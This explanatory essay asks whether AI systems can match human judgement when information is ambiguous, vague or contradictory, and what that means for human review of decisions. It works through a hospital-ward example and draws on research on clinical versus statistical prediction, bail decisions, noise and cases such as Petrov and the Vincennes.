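# Can AI match human judgement when information is ambiguous or contradictory, and what follows for human oversight of decisions

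## What counts as ambiguity, contradiction and judgement

Judgement means reaching a conclusion or choice that the available information and rules do not settle. A doctor uses it when test results disagree, and a judge uses it when the wording of a statute does not fit the case neatly. Many people believe that only humans do this well, and that every important decision therefore needs a person with the power to stop or change it. Organisations have begun to give such work to large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind ChatGPT. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) mentions an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", online platforms that use LLMs to label hate speech, and judges who consult them on the ordinary meaning of legal terms. Whether AI can match people at this work depends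 on the kind of unclear case, because some have a right answer and others do not.

### One patient, six problems

A nurse on a hospital ward has written in a patient's notes that he is stable, but the monitor beside his bed shows his breathing getting faster and his blood pressure drifting down. The doctor on call has to decide whether to move him to intensive care, where staff could watch him more closely and treat him more aggressively, but where beds are scarce. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) begins with nearly the same situation. Most people would call it ambiguous, but that word covers at least five different problems on this ward, and decision theorists use it for a sixth.

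A question, instruction or term is ambiguous in the strict sense when it has two or more distinct legitimate readings. "Stable", said of a patient, could mean that his condition has not changed since the last check or that he is in no danger. The first can be true when the second is false, because a man can be very ill and unchanged for days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as a simple example and notes that "ambiguous" is itself ambiguous, since it can mean either doubtful or having several meanings. In a cricket report only one reading of "bat" is legitimate, so nobody has to exercise judgement over it, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues leave such cases out of their discussion.

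Suppose the nurse explains that she meant "in no danger", and the hospital's rule is to move any patient whose deterioration is severe. The word "severe" is vague because it has a single meaning with no sharp boundary, and this patient is near where the boundary would be. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man 180 centimetres in height. There is no absolute answer to whether he is tall. Many words that matter in practice are both ambiguous and vague. In an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and there are still borderline cases after someone has chosen emotional harm. They use "ambiguity" to cover both conditions. The distinction matters here because asking the speaker what she meant can resolve an ambiguity but does little to settle a vague boundary.

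Some of the doctor's difficulty comes from missing facts. The nurse's note has no time on it, and the laboratory has not yet returned a blood test. In ordinary speech people call this ambiguity too, but a clear statement can still leave something out. If a man with three sisters says that he is going to visit one of them, his words are not ambiguous; he just hasn't said which sister. Context often fills the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who orders filet mignon without saying whether he wants it cooked. He would expect it cooked in a restaurant but raw at a butcher's.

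Evidence is contradictory when sources support conclusions that cannot all be true. Here, the nurse's note supports leaving the patient where he is, and the monitor supports moving him. Carletti and colleagues give several reasons why sources diverge in this way. They may describe different times, one may be less reliable than the other, or one may be an incorrect forecast from an external tool. Some apparent contradictions disappear once the reason is known. If the nurse wrote her note at six and the decline began at nine, the note was true at the time, but the doctor did not know when she wrote it. A full contradiction needs two claims about the same thing at the same moment, such as a normal blood pressure that the nurse took by hand while the monitor showed a low one.

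The doctor may clear all of this up and still not know what to do. Perhaps the patient has said that he does not want to spend his last weeks attached to machines, but his daughter wants everything done. Or perhaps only one intensive care bed is left, and a younger patient may need it by morning. People can agree on every fact in such cases and still disagree about what to do, because their values conflict. Values can also conflict over the meaning of a single word. An employer who asks for the most "qualified" candidate has not said which qualities matter more, so whoever defines the word makes that choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to "democracy", "justice" and "fairness" as concepts that rival communities interpret differently, so that defining them is an exercise of power as well as a matter of language.

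The sixth problem is that nobody has told the doctor how likely the patient is to collapse if he stays on the ward. Decision theorists call unknown odds like these "ambiguity", a usage that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has exactly 50 of each colour, and the other has them in a proportion that the player does not know. The player wins $100 for drawing a ball of a given colour. A player might put the chance of red at one half for either urn, but would have firm knowledge behind the estimate for the first urn and almost none for the second. Ellsberg used "ambiguity" to describe this quality of the information behind an estimate, which he said depends on the information's amount, type, reliability and agreement.

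Ellsberg's urns involve unknown odds, whereas the nurse's "stable" has more than one meaning. Both kinds of ambiguity can arise on a ward. Ellsberg remarked that his kind may be high even where information is plentiful, particularly where opinion and evidence conflict. A doctor with a full chart and a contradictory note is in that position, because conflicting evidence tends to leave the odds unknown too. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, report that theorists use "ambiguity", "uncertainty" and "Knightian uncertainty" interchangeably for unknown probabilities. The last term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished unknown probabilities from "risk", where the probabilities are known or calculable. "Unknown odds" is plainer and leaves "ambiguity" free for words and questions with more than one reading.

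### Which problems have an answer that someone can check

The six problems differ in what, if anything, could later show that the doctor had been right.

| Problem | The question on the ward | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Several readings | What did "stable" mean? | The nurse can say, if she had one meaning in mind |
| Vague boundary | Is this decline "severe"? | No fact; the hospital can only choose a cut-off |
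| Missing facts | When did she write the note? | A time stamp, or the nurse's own recollection |
| Contradictory evidence | Is he getting worse? | Repeat measurements, or the course of the illness |
| Conflicting values | Whose wishes should prevail? | No fact; consent, law or an agreed procedure can end the dispute |
| Unknown odds | How likely is a collapse? | Records of many similar patients, where they exist |

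When facts are missing or evidence is contradictory, AI matches human judgement if it is as accurate as people are. For example, whether a patient was deteriorating has a correct answer, so an AI system that gets it right more often than doctors do has better judgement on that question, whatever the doctors think of it.

Judgements about borderline cases of a vague term can't be scored for accuracy in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, no amount of conceptual analysis or empirical investigation can settle such a case. One of the entry's examples is whether removing one head from a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. Stipulating that it does would replace the question with a different one that merely sounds the same. Hospitals often make such stipulations, with good reason, because staff need a rule they can follow in the middle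 of the night. Once a hospital has set a cut-off, a machine can be right or wrong about whether a patient has passed it, but the hospital chose that cut-off, and others may reasonably choose differently.

When boundaries are vague or values conflict, two weaker tests therefore remain. The first is agreement, meaning that the machine gives the answer people give. The second is acceptability, meaning that the people affected, or people qualified to judge, would regard the answer as reasonable even if they would have chosen another. A machine can fail the first test and pass the second, just as two doctors may disagree about who should get the last bed but each concede that the other's decision was defensible.

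Judgements about ambiguity and unknown odds can be checked in some cases but not in others. The nurse can say what she meant, but a statute has no single author to ask, and a platform's rule against "hate speech" may have several drafters who each understood it differently. The patient will either collapse or not, but that one outcome is weak evidence of whether the doctor's choice was sound. Even if he collapses, leaving him on the ward may have been a good decision. Only many similar cases can show whether the doctor estimated the odds well, and some decisions have no similar cases.

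Some writers reserve the word "judgement" for questions that have an answer. *Judgment Endnotes*, which the education non-profit Character Lab published with its guide to the subject, defines a matter of judgement as a question whose correct answer nobody yet knows, though it is reasonable to expect that one exists and that qualified people will disagree only within limits. This places judgement between fact and opinion. The definition covers the question of whether the patient is getting worse, but not the dispute between the patient and his daughter. That dispute is the sort of decision many people least want to hand to a machine, so the broader definition at the start covers both.

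### Three yardsticks

Whether a machine matches human judgement depends on which human, or what other standard, it is compared with. One option is the average practitioner, in this case whichever doctor is on call. This is the relevant comparison for a hospital asking whether a machine would improve on the care its patients now get. Another option is a panel of the best experts, such as experienced intensive care specialists with time to discuss the case. A machine could comfortably beat the average doctor but fall short of the panel, so it could fairly be described as either better or worse than doctors. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a paper on tests of natural language understanding, recommends publishing each person's answers so that others can work out the best and worst participants' scores and the gap between them, which a single human average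 conceals.

The third yardstick is the eventual outcome, meaning what turned out to be true regardless of what anyone thought at the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes "oracle accuracy", the rate at which answers match the truth, from the rate at which two people agree with each other. Where researchers cannot observe the truth, they commonly treat people's answers, singly or combined, as if they were the truth, so a machine that is more accurate than those people is marked wrong when it is right and they are not.

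Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 percent of cases, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases. A machine that never made a mistake would agree with either doctor in only 90 percent of cases, so marking it against one doctor's answers would count that doctor's errors as the machine's. A machine that gave all the same answers as the doctor, including the wrong ones, would score 100 percent. Pooling several doctors' answers helps when their errors are independent, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

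Outcomes are also an imperfect test of a decision, because the decision can change the outcome. If the doctor moves the patient and treatment works, the patient never collapses, and his record looks much like that of a man who would have been fine on the ward. Outcomes are therefore better for judging a diagnosis that a later test can confirm than a choice of treatment, and they are hardly any use for judging a conflict of values.

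### The machine and the person beside it

An LLM is a system that developers train to predict text and then tune to follow instructions. In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text. The trained model produces an answer one fragment at a time, adding each to the text before generating the next. Tuning uses sample answers and people's ratings to make the model reply to a request instead of merely continuing it. A hospital could give such a system the nurse's note, the vital signs and the transfer policy and get back a written recommendation. The word "stable" would go in as the nurse wrote it, and the recommendation might rest on one reading of it without anyone noticing that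 there were two, a risk that Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse.

A statistical risk score is a much narrower tool. Its designers select a few inputs, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, and use the records of past patients to estimate how much weight each should have. The resulting formula turns a new patient's values into the probability of one defined event within a fixed period. In logistic regression, a common method, the formula adds up the weighted inputs to a total z and converts it into a probability by calculating 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The same inputs always give the same number, but that precision can mislead, because different formulas can give very different numbers for the same patient. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a 70-year-old smoker whose details they put into five online heart disease calculators in May 2010. The estimates of his ten-year risk ran from 25 to 53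 percent, which left his actual odds unknown. A formula of this kind also cannot include a word like "stable" until somebody has turned it into a number, so a person resolves the ambiguity before the calculation begins, whereas an LLM can take in the word itself and resolve the ambiguity during processing.

A human in the loop is an arrangement in which a person must approve, or can change, a system's decision before it takes effect. The two versions differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a doctor must approve a patient's transfer, the patient stays where he is until she signs; if she can only change the decision, the transfer goes ahead unless she steps in. An audit of the month's transfers does not count, because it comes after the decisions have taken effect. Some arrangements send only some cases to a person. A system may refuse to answer because it is too unsure, which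 is called abstention. The hospital may then have it pass the case to a doctor, which is called deferral; otherwise the patient is left without a decision.

The doctor overrides the system when she departs from its recommendation. An override may correct the system's mistake or replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one, so a high override rate does not by itself show that supervision is working. A low rate could mean that the recommendations are good, or it could be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor who signs each transfer a few seconds after it appears on her screen is in the loop by definition, though she may not have looked at the monitor or the nurse's note.

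## The argument that judgement belongs to people, and people's own record

A hospital that makes a doctor sign each transfer is relying on her to contribute something the machine can't. Many writers have said that she contributes judgement, one of the most recent being Blair Effron in *Humans Possess One Thing That A.I. Does Not* (2026). Effron, who co-founded the investment bank Centerview Partners, recalls a college seminar about 14th-century English chancery judges, who had to settle property disputes from conflicting testimony and incomplete records. He thinks company boards face the same kind of problem. He describes judgement as the capacity to arbitrate among competing values and differences of opinion when no choice can satisfy them all, and calls it "a uniquely human skill".

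The claim that judgement belongs to people can mean three things. It can mean that machines perform worse than people and will get more of the difficult cases wrong. It can mean that machines cannot truly judge, however good their answers, because nothing is at stake for them. Or it can mean that only people may rightly decide certain matters for other people, even if a machine would decide them well.

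The three claims need different support. Suppose a hospital compares a year of transfer decisions and finds that the machine missed fewer deteriorating patients than the doctors did, with no more false alarms. That is strong evidence against the claim that machines perform worse. It has no bearing on whether a machine can care or who has the right to choose, since neither of those claims depends on the doctors being more accurate. If the doctors had done better, the hospital would have had a good reason to keep them in charge, but it would still have learned nothing about the other two claims.

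### Do machines perform worse?

The best-known argument that people do some work better than machines comes from air traffic control. In 1951 ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised an American government board on how to divide the work between people and machines. Their list in Fitts (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, assigned machines the jobs that need speed, force, repetition, calculation or many simultaneous activities. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and judgement, which "appears to be unique in the human". The psychologists attributed judgement largely to memory. An experienced controller facing an unfamiliar emergency can recall similar ones he has seen or heard about, and the machines of 1951 were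 bad at such selective recall.

An LLM, which can relate a new case to a vast amount of text, comes much closer to it. Fitts and his colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, so their list is best read as a description of the technology of its time. The list also offers little support for having a person supervise a machine. People who watch equipment for long periods with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, so the psychologists proposed that machines should monitor humans. Many organisations have since chosen to have people monitor machines instead. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 Straits Times column that revisits Fitts's list, mentions that Amazon reportedly requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

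The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a reason to expect the gap to last. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that a rule is useless to someone who cannot tell when it applies. A programmer can write a second rule for when to apply the first, but the second rule also depends on context, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, with bodies, needs and purposes that make some facts stand out. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages from novice to expert. A novice nurse calls the doctor when blood pressure falls below a number she has memorised. An expert sees that the patient is in trouble without following a rule, so she may be unable to name one.

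Dreyfus was writing about programs made of hand-written rules, and he was largely right about them. His regress doesn't apply in the same form to an LLM, because the model learns what is relevant to what from its training text, without developers writing it down. It is still unclear how much skill gets into text, since a nurse who notices that a man's colour is wrong may not put it in her notes. Dreyfus's account also implies that people's advantage depends on practice. Rousse and Scapini (2026), who apply the account to AI, describe experts whose job is increasingly to validate work they may be unable to do themselves. They warn that AI appears to be eroding the entry-level jobs in which people used to acquire the judgement needed for this.

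In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI forms its conclusions from past data, whereas people can hold a theory that the data do not yet support and then produce the data that would support it. They call this mismatch between belief and data "data-belief asymmetry". They imagine an LLM in 1633, trained on everything written up to that date. Nearly all of the astronomy in its training text would put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would label Galileo as deluded.

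Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than about 50 pounds and concluded that a human flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, agreed. In 1903 Samuel Langley's machine failed publicly, nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew. Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who matched belief to evidence would have given up. The Wrights instead had a theory that the problem consisted of lift, propulsion and steering, and they used it to choose their experiments.

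The example shows that some discoveries happen only if somebody believes a theory before the evidence supports it. It does not show that people are good at knowing when to do so, and Felin and Holweg admit that they picked it "opportunistically". They did not count the inventors who held equally firm theories and were wrong. A doctor who remains sure that her patient is stable while the monitor shows him getting worse is also holding on to a theory against the data.

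Part of Felin and Holweg's evidence about machines is also out of date. They cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as a challenge that exposed the limits of LLMs. The researcher François Chollet published this set of puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems unlike those in its training data. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5 percent on the first version of the test. Felin and Holweg had said in a footnote that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they considered human.

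Effron supports his essay with two deals. In one, an AI-assisted analysis recommended that a company sell its slow-growing unit, but the company's advisers preferred to sell the volatile one. He concedes that it is too soon to know who was right. In the other, an AI model suggested an acquisition price that seemed low to him because the two chief executives had a fraught relationship. The seller rejected that price and later accepted a higher one. The second deal is better evidence, but Effron doesn't say whether anyone gave the model information about the relationship. If nobody did, people without that information might have suggested the same price. The seller's acceptance also doesn't show that the business was worth the extra money.

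A simulation of the car industry, run by researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School, gives the claim firmer support. According to the school, AI systems playing chief executive were faster than human executives at designing high-performing products and controlling costs, but failed when market conditions changed unexpectedly. The human executives had built in some flexibility. The researchers published the work in 2024, and developers have since replaced the models they tested, but they found the weakness that defenders of human judgement would predict.

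In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) argues that AI cannot be relied on for judgement in military strategy, partly because the data needed to avoid surprise are often missing, corrupted or faked by an adversary. Human analysts face the same problems with data. Showing that people should keep the job would therefore require a comparison showing that they cope better with bad data than AI does.

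### Does judgement require something at stake?

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, accepted that machines might outperform people at many tasks. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) he distinguished "reckoning", the calculating ability that computers have in abundance, from "judgment", which is deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsibility to the world. He drew on the philosopher John Haugeland, who had complained that computers "don't give a damn". A reckoning system manipulates representations of a patient, while a person exercising judgment knows that the patient exists, that the chart may be wrong about him, and that such an error matters.

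For Smith, a machine that always sends the right patients to intensive care has reckoned extremely well, while a doctor who agonises over a patient and gets it wrong has still judged, though badly. A hospital's accuracy figures therefore can neither refute nor support him. Under the broader definition of judgement, which is reaching a conclusion that information and rules do not settle, a machine judges when it recommends a transfer based on conflicting evidence. Smith requires something more, and whether a machine could ever have it is a question about minds.

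His argument has a practical side. A system with no concern for the world beyond its data might fail to notice when the data no longer match the world, for example when a sensor has slipped off a patient's finger. Researchers can test that prediction by measuring errors. But having a stake may also make decisions worse. A judge who fears bad press has a lot at stake in releasing a defendant, although that fear doesn't help him assess the defendant. And a doctor may be capable of caring about each patient, but the hospital gets little benefit from that capacity if the doctor approves transfers without reading the notes.

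### Who may decide?

Economists use "judgement" in a narrower sense that helps show where values enter a decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as the chance that a patient will collapse. Judgement is "the specification of payoffs", meaning how good or bad each outcome would be.

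Suppose intensive care would certainly prevent a patient's collapse, and the only downside is that someone else loses the bed. If the hospital regards a collapse as ten times worse than losing a bed, it should move every patient whose chance of collapse is above one in ten. If it regards a collapse as four times worse, the threshold rises to one in four. A patient with a 15 percent chance would get the bed under the first policy but not the second. A better model could estimate that chance more accurately, but no forecast can determine how much worse the hospital should consider a collapse than a lost bed.

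Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that a fall in the price of prediction makes this kind of judgement more valuable, much as a fall in the price of bread increases demand for butter, because somebody has to decide what to do about each new forecast. The exception is when people can specify the payoffs in advance, since one judgement then covers thousands of cases and a machine can handle each of them. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) reaches a similar result in a formal model, where the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends a great deal on whether it makes automation possible.

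In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) conclude that reliance on AI will make the human element in war more important. They expect automation to suit military logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. They expect people to keep strategy and command, where data are poor, goals are disputed, and an enemy will try to change any problem they find a machine has solved. They support this with reasoning and military history rather than a test of machines against officers.

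They also assumed that machines could not supply the payoffs. An LLM tuned on people's ratings will readily rank outcomes in a situation nobody specified in advance, whether or not anyone should accept its ranking. Lindsay himself asked, in remarks published by Georgia Tech, when people would automate judgement and whether parts of it could not be automated at all.

The more durable objection is that people should decide how much each outcome matters. Schneier, in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, expects the best AI to eventually outperform people on fact-based tasks, even people working with AI. He thinks people will still have to decide between conflicting values, such as one person's right to play music and a neighbour's right to quiet, because no fact settles the dispute. This argument rests on legitimacy and accountability, so it would hold however accurate AI became. But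 it doesn't establish which person should decide. On the ward, the patient has a much better claim than the doctor to decide whether to spend his last weeks attached to machines. A doctor who signs off without knowing the patient's wishes follows the rule requiring human approval without serving its purpose.

Micha Kaiser, Cass Sunstein and Lucia Reisch asked people in six countries about ten decisions, including layoffs, health choices and family holidays. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that majorities generally preferred a human decision-maker to an algorithm. A hospital has reason to take that preference seriously, but it is not evidence of whether people or algorithms make fewer mistakes.

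### Formulas against experts

Psychologists began comparing people's mistakes with those of formulas long before LLMs existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a University of Minnesota psychologist who also treated patients, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms an opinion. In the statistical method, a formula or table turns the facts into a prediction, and nobody adjusts it. Meehl found about 20 studies in which researchers had tried both on questions such as who would succeed in training or break the terms of parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

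William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than the experts. The formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. Most of the rest were close to ties. The experts' level of experience made little difference. The experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, where one might expect a perceptive person to have the advantage.

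An average gap of 10 percent is modest, and a formula that only ties with an expert is attractive mainly because it is cheaper. The conditions also favoured the formulas, because researchers can only build one where the outcomes of earlier cases are known. The studies did not cover disputes over values. The formulas' inputs often came from people, and could include a nurse's rating of a patient's distress. Meehl argued that people are good at noticing things but much worse at combining what they notice.

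Inconsistency makes people's judgement less accurate. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated individual clinicians who diagnosed patients from a personality test. Each formula used only the weights that the clinician appeared to give to each part of the test. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied those weights the same way every time.

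This advantage doesn't automatically carry over to LLMs, which can give different answers to the same question or change their answer when someone rewords the question. Grove's figures undermine the assumption that experts are hard to beat, but we need separate evidence on how physicians compare with LLMs.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on his age, academic subject and introversion. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90 percent estimate. The formula did not account for broken legs, because they are too rare to have appeared in the records its designers used.

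Defenders of human review often have cases like this in mind, and Effron's quarrelling chief executives may be one. But in a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many such exceptions and were less accurate than if they had always followed it.

Suppose a formula answers yes or no and is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. If a doctor reviewed them and reversed 100 answers at random, she would correct about 20 and spoil about 80, leaving about 740 right. To break even, half of the answers she reverses must be wrong, even though only a fifth of all the formula's answers are. A clear fact such as a broken leg easily meets that standard, but a vague feeling that this patient is different usually won't.

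The broken-leg exception also depends on what information the machine can accept. Someone who knows about the broken leg cannot enter it into a formula that has only three inputs, but can tell an LLM about it in a sentence. People's remaining advantage is what they know but do not write down or do not think to mention. A person who reviews an LLM's recommendation is therefore more useful if she has seen the patient than if she has only read the same notes as the LLM.

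### Bail in New York

Judges who decide on bail have information that a formula lacks, because they see the defendant in court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested how well judges use that information in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), with records of several hundred thousand New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court, which the researchers could check. They trained a model to predict whether defendants would return from their age, current charge and previous record, leaving out race.

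Nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, so the records contain outcomes only for those whom judges released. A model might look good simply because it was scored on the easier cases. To avoid this, the researchers used differences between judges. Cases reach New York judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released and used the model to pick the riskiest of them for jail, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. They knew what each of these people had done after release, so they could compare the model's extra jailings with the stricter judge's.

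In one simulation of the whole city, following the model instead of the judges cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released did not return or otherwise defaulted. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and as with Goldberg's clinicians, the model did better than the people it imitated. What the judges saw in the courtroom seems to have misled them more than it helped.

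The result comes from a simulation, and judges who received the model's scores might not follow them. It also assumes that judges had the same goal as the model. A judge who releases a risky defendant because he has a job and small children may have predicted the risk correctly but given weight to something the researchers did not count. The researchers tested several other goals, including lower rates of violent crime and smaller racial disparities, and still found gains. But somebody has to choose between fewer missed court dates and fewer people in jail, or some mixture of the two, and the model provides no basis for that choice. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges were poor at prediction, and left others to decide the payoffs, meaning how much each outcome is worth.

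### Experts who disagree with one another

When there is no outcome to check a judgement against, researchers can still test whether experts agree. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected evidence on this in their 2021 book *Noise*. They define "noise" as unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same, and "bias" as an average error in one direction.

Researchers gave several underwriters at an insurance company the same descriptions of customers and asked each to set a premium. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent. The median difference was 55 percent, so a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter was available. Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by 55 percent of their average.

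Judges did no better in a study from the early 1980s that the book discusses. In it, 208 American federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and proposed sentences. They agreed unanimously on whether to imprison the offender in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by 3.8 years on average. Since they all had the same written facts, the differences came from the judges themselves.

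When a true value exists, the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. If experts estimating the cost of a claim are too high by 3 units on average and scatter around that average by 4, their average squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A formula with the same bias and no scatter has an error of only 9, so it can be more accurate than the experts without any insight that they lack. However, a biased formula makes the same mistake about everyone, and a company that uses one for all its customers loses the chance that another underwriter would have seen things differently. In the account by Cambridge Judge Business School, Reisch makes the related point that an algorithm that learns from biased data is likely to reproduce the bias.

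A judge's sentence has no true value in this sense, so the study does not show that any judge was wrong. But it weakens the idea that a human decision is valuable because it responds to the particular case, since some of the variation in sentences was unrelated to the case.

### When experience can be trusted

Expert intuition still has value. Gary Klein, a psychologist who had spent years studying firefighters and nurses, thought that researchers like Kahneman underrated it. The two worked through their disagreement in a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback.

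Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Klein's colleagues had found that these nurses could sometimes recognise an infection in a premature baby before the blood test was positive. Stock-pickers and long-range political forecasters don't meet both conditions, because the events they try to predict are too irregular, but they still feel confident. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

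Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was famous for detecting typhoid before its symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and he gave them the disease because he did not wash his hands between patients, so his correct predictions seemed to confirm his skill. The doctor on the ward has a milder version of this problem, since a patient who recovers in intensive care may never have needed to go there.

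The two conditions also suggest that a formula will have its largest advantage in irregular environments. Weak cues may still predict a little there, and a formula fitted to thousands of records can detect them and use them consistently, whereas a person is likely to miss them or see patterns that are not there. But in a truly new situation there may be neither useful records for a formula nor relevant practice for an expert, and the case for relying on either is then weak.

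### Petrov and the Vincennes

A famous example used to argue for keeping a human in the loop dates from 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty when a satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said that he had not been certain. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. Ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

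Five years later, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. Crew members identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The captain ordered his crew to fire, and they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that under stress the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

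Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes each had a theory about what was happening and kept to it when their instruments contradicted it. Felin and Holweg would say Petrov was right to believe something that went beyond the data, but their account gives no way of telling him apart, at the time, from the sailors who were sure that the airliner was diving. Neither he nor they could have had the kind of practice that Kahneman and Klein require, since nobody gets regular feedback on whether they can recognise a real attack.

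People remember Petrov because he was right and the stakes were enormous, so his case doesn't show how officers usually respond to alarms. Another officer on the same shift might have reported an attack. His success also doesn't show that the decision required a person, because an engineer could have written his main reasons into a rule that treats a small number of launches as doubtful until radar confirms them. The Vincennes case is also weak evidence for automation. Aegis had the correct altitude, but a fully automatic system might still have misidentified the aircraft, or fired on other days when the data were wrong. Comparing people with machines would require knowing how often each raises a false alarm and how often each misses a real attack, over many similar alarms. There have been far too few nuclear warnings to measure those rates.

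## Noticing that a question has more than one reading

Petrov knew he had to decide whether the attack was real. On the ward, the doctor or the AI system first has to notice that the nurse's note is unclear, because "stable" can mean unchanged or in no danger. A careful reader spots both readings and works out how they differ. The reader can then ask the nurse what she meant, give an answer for each reading, or pick the more likely one and carry on.

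Picking one reading is often sensible, and people routinely do it without thinking, because conversation would be tedious if they didn't. It is riskier when the reader hasn't noticed another reading, because she then has no reason to consider what would happen if she were wrong.

### When a question is worth asking

A clarifying question is worth asking when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the most likely reading is wrong, L is the loss from acting on that reading if it is wrong, and c is the loss from stopping to ask.

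Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance the nurse meant something other than what the system assumes. Acting on the wrong reading would do harm equivalent to 200 minutes of staff time, and phoning her takes 3 minutes. The expected loss from not asking is 0.3 × 200 = 60 minutes, so the system should ask. If the only consequence were a letter that takes 5 minutes to correct, the expected loss would be 1.5 minutes, which is less than the phone call takes, so the system should pick a reading and proceed.

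The loss is zero if both readings lead to the same action. When the monitor alone justifies moving the patient, nobody needs to phone the nurse, however unclear her note is. The chance of a useful reply matters too. If the nurse has gone home and there is only a 1 in 30 chance of reaching her, phoning saves 2 minutes on average and is no longer worth the 3 minutes it takes.

Answering each reading saves the user from having to answer a clarifying question, but it becomes tedious when there are many readings. It can be the better choice when people have left something open on purpose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention diplomats who draft clauses loosely so that states with different interests can sign them. If an assistant insisted on knowing which reading they intended, they could lose the agreement.

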